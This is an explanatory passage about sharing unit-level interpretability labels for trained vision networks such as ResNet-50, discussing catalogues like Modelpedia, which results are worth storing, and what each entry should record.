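Many researchers study the same few trained networks, such as the standard ResNet-50, and each group that labels their units repeats similar work. MIT CSAIL's pages of Network Dissection results were an early way to share labels. Modelpedia (2026), a newer project by Bernat, Płudowski and colleagues, catalogues findings about trained models. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that catalogues like this could collect LINE's results and help researchers study how vision models represent concepts.

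A catalogue would be most useful for results that take a lot of resources to produce, such as MAIA's experiments, human ratings and ablations. CLIP-Dissect's labels take so little computation that it may be easier to compute them again. Sharing would also let researchers combine one group's label for a unit with another group's measurement of what several tasks use it for.

Each label's entry has to identify the exact weights, layer and unit, the probe dataset, and the method's settings. A label for one ResNet-50 doesn't apply to another trained from a different random start. Fine-tuning can also make a label outdated, as it did for nearly half of the fifth-layer units in the AlexNets that Zhou, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned.

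Entries should also include more than the winning label. Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend publishing LINE's whole scoreboard, since a single label can give false confidence about a polysemantic unit. The scoreboard records concepts that failed to activate the unit, so other groups don't have to test them again.
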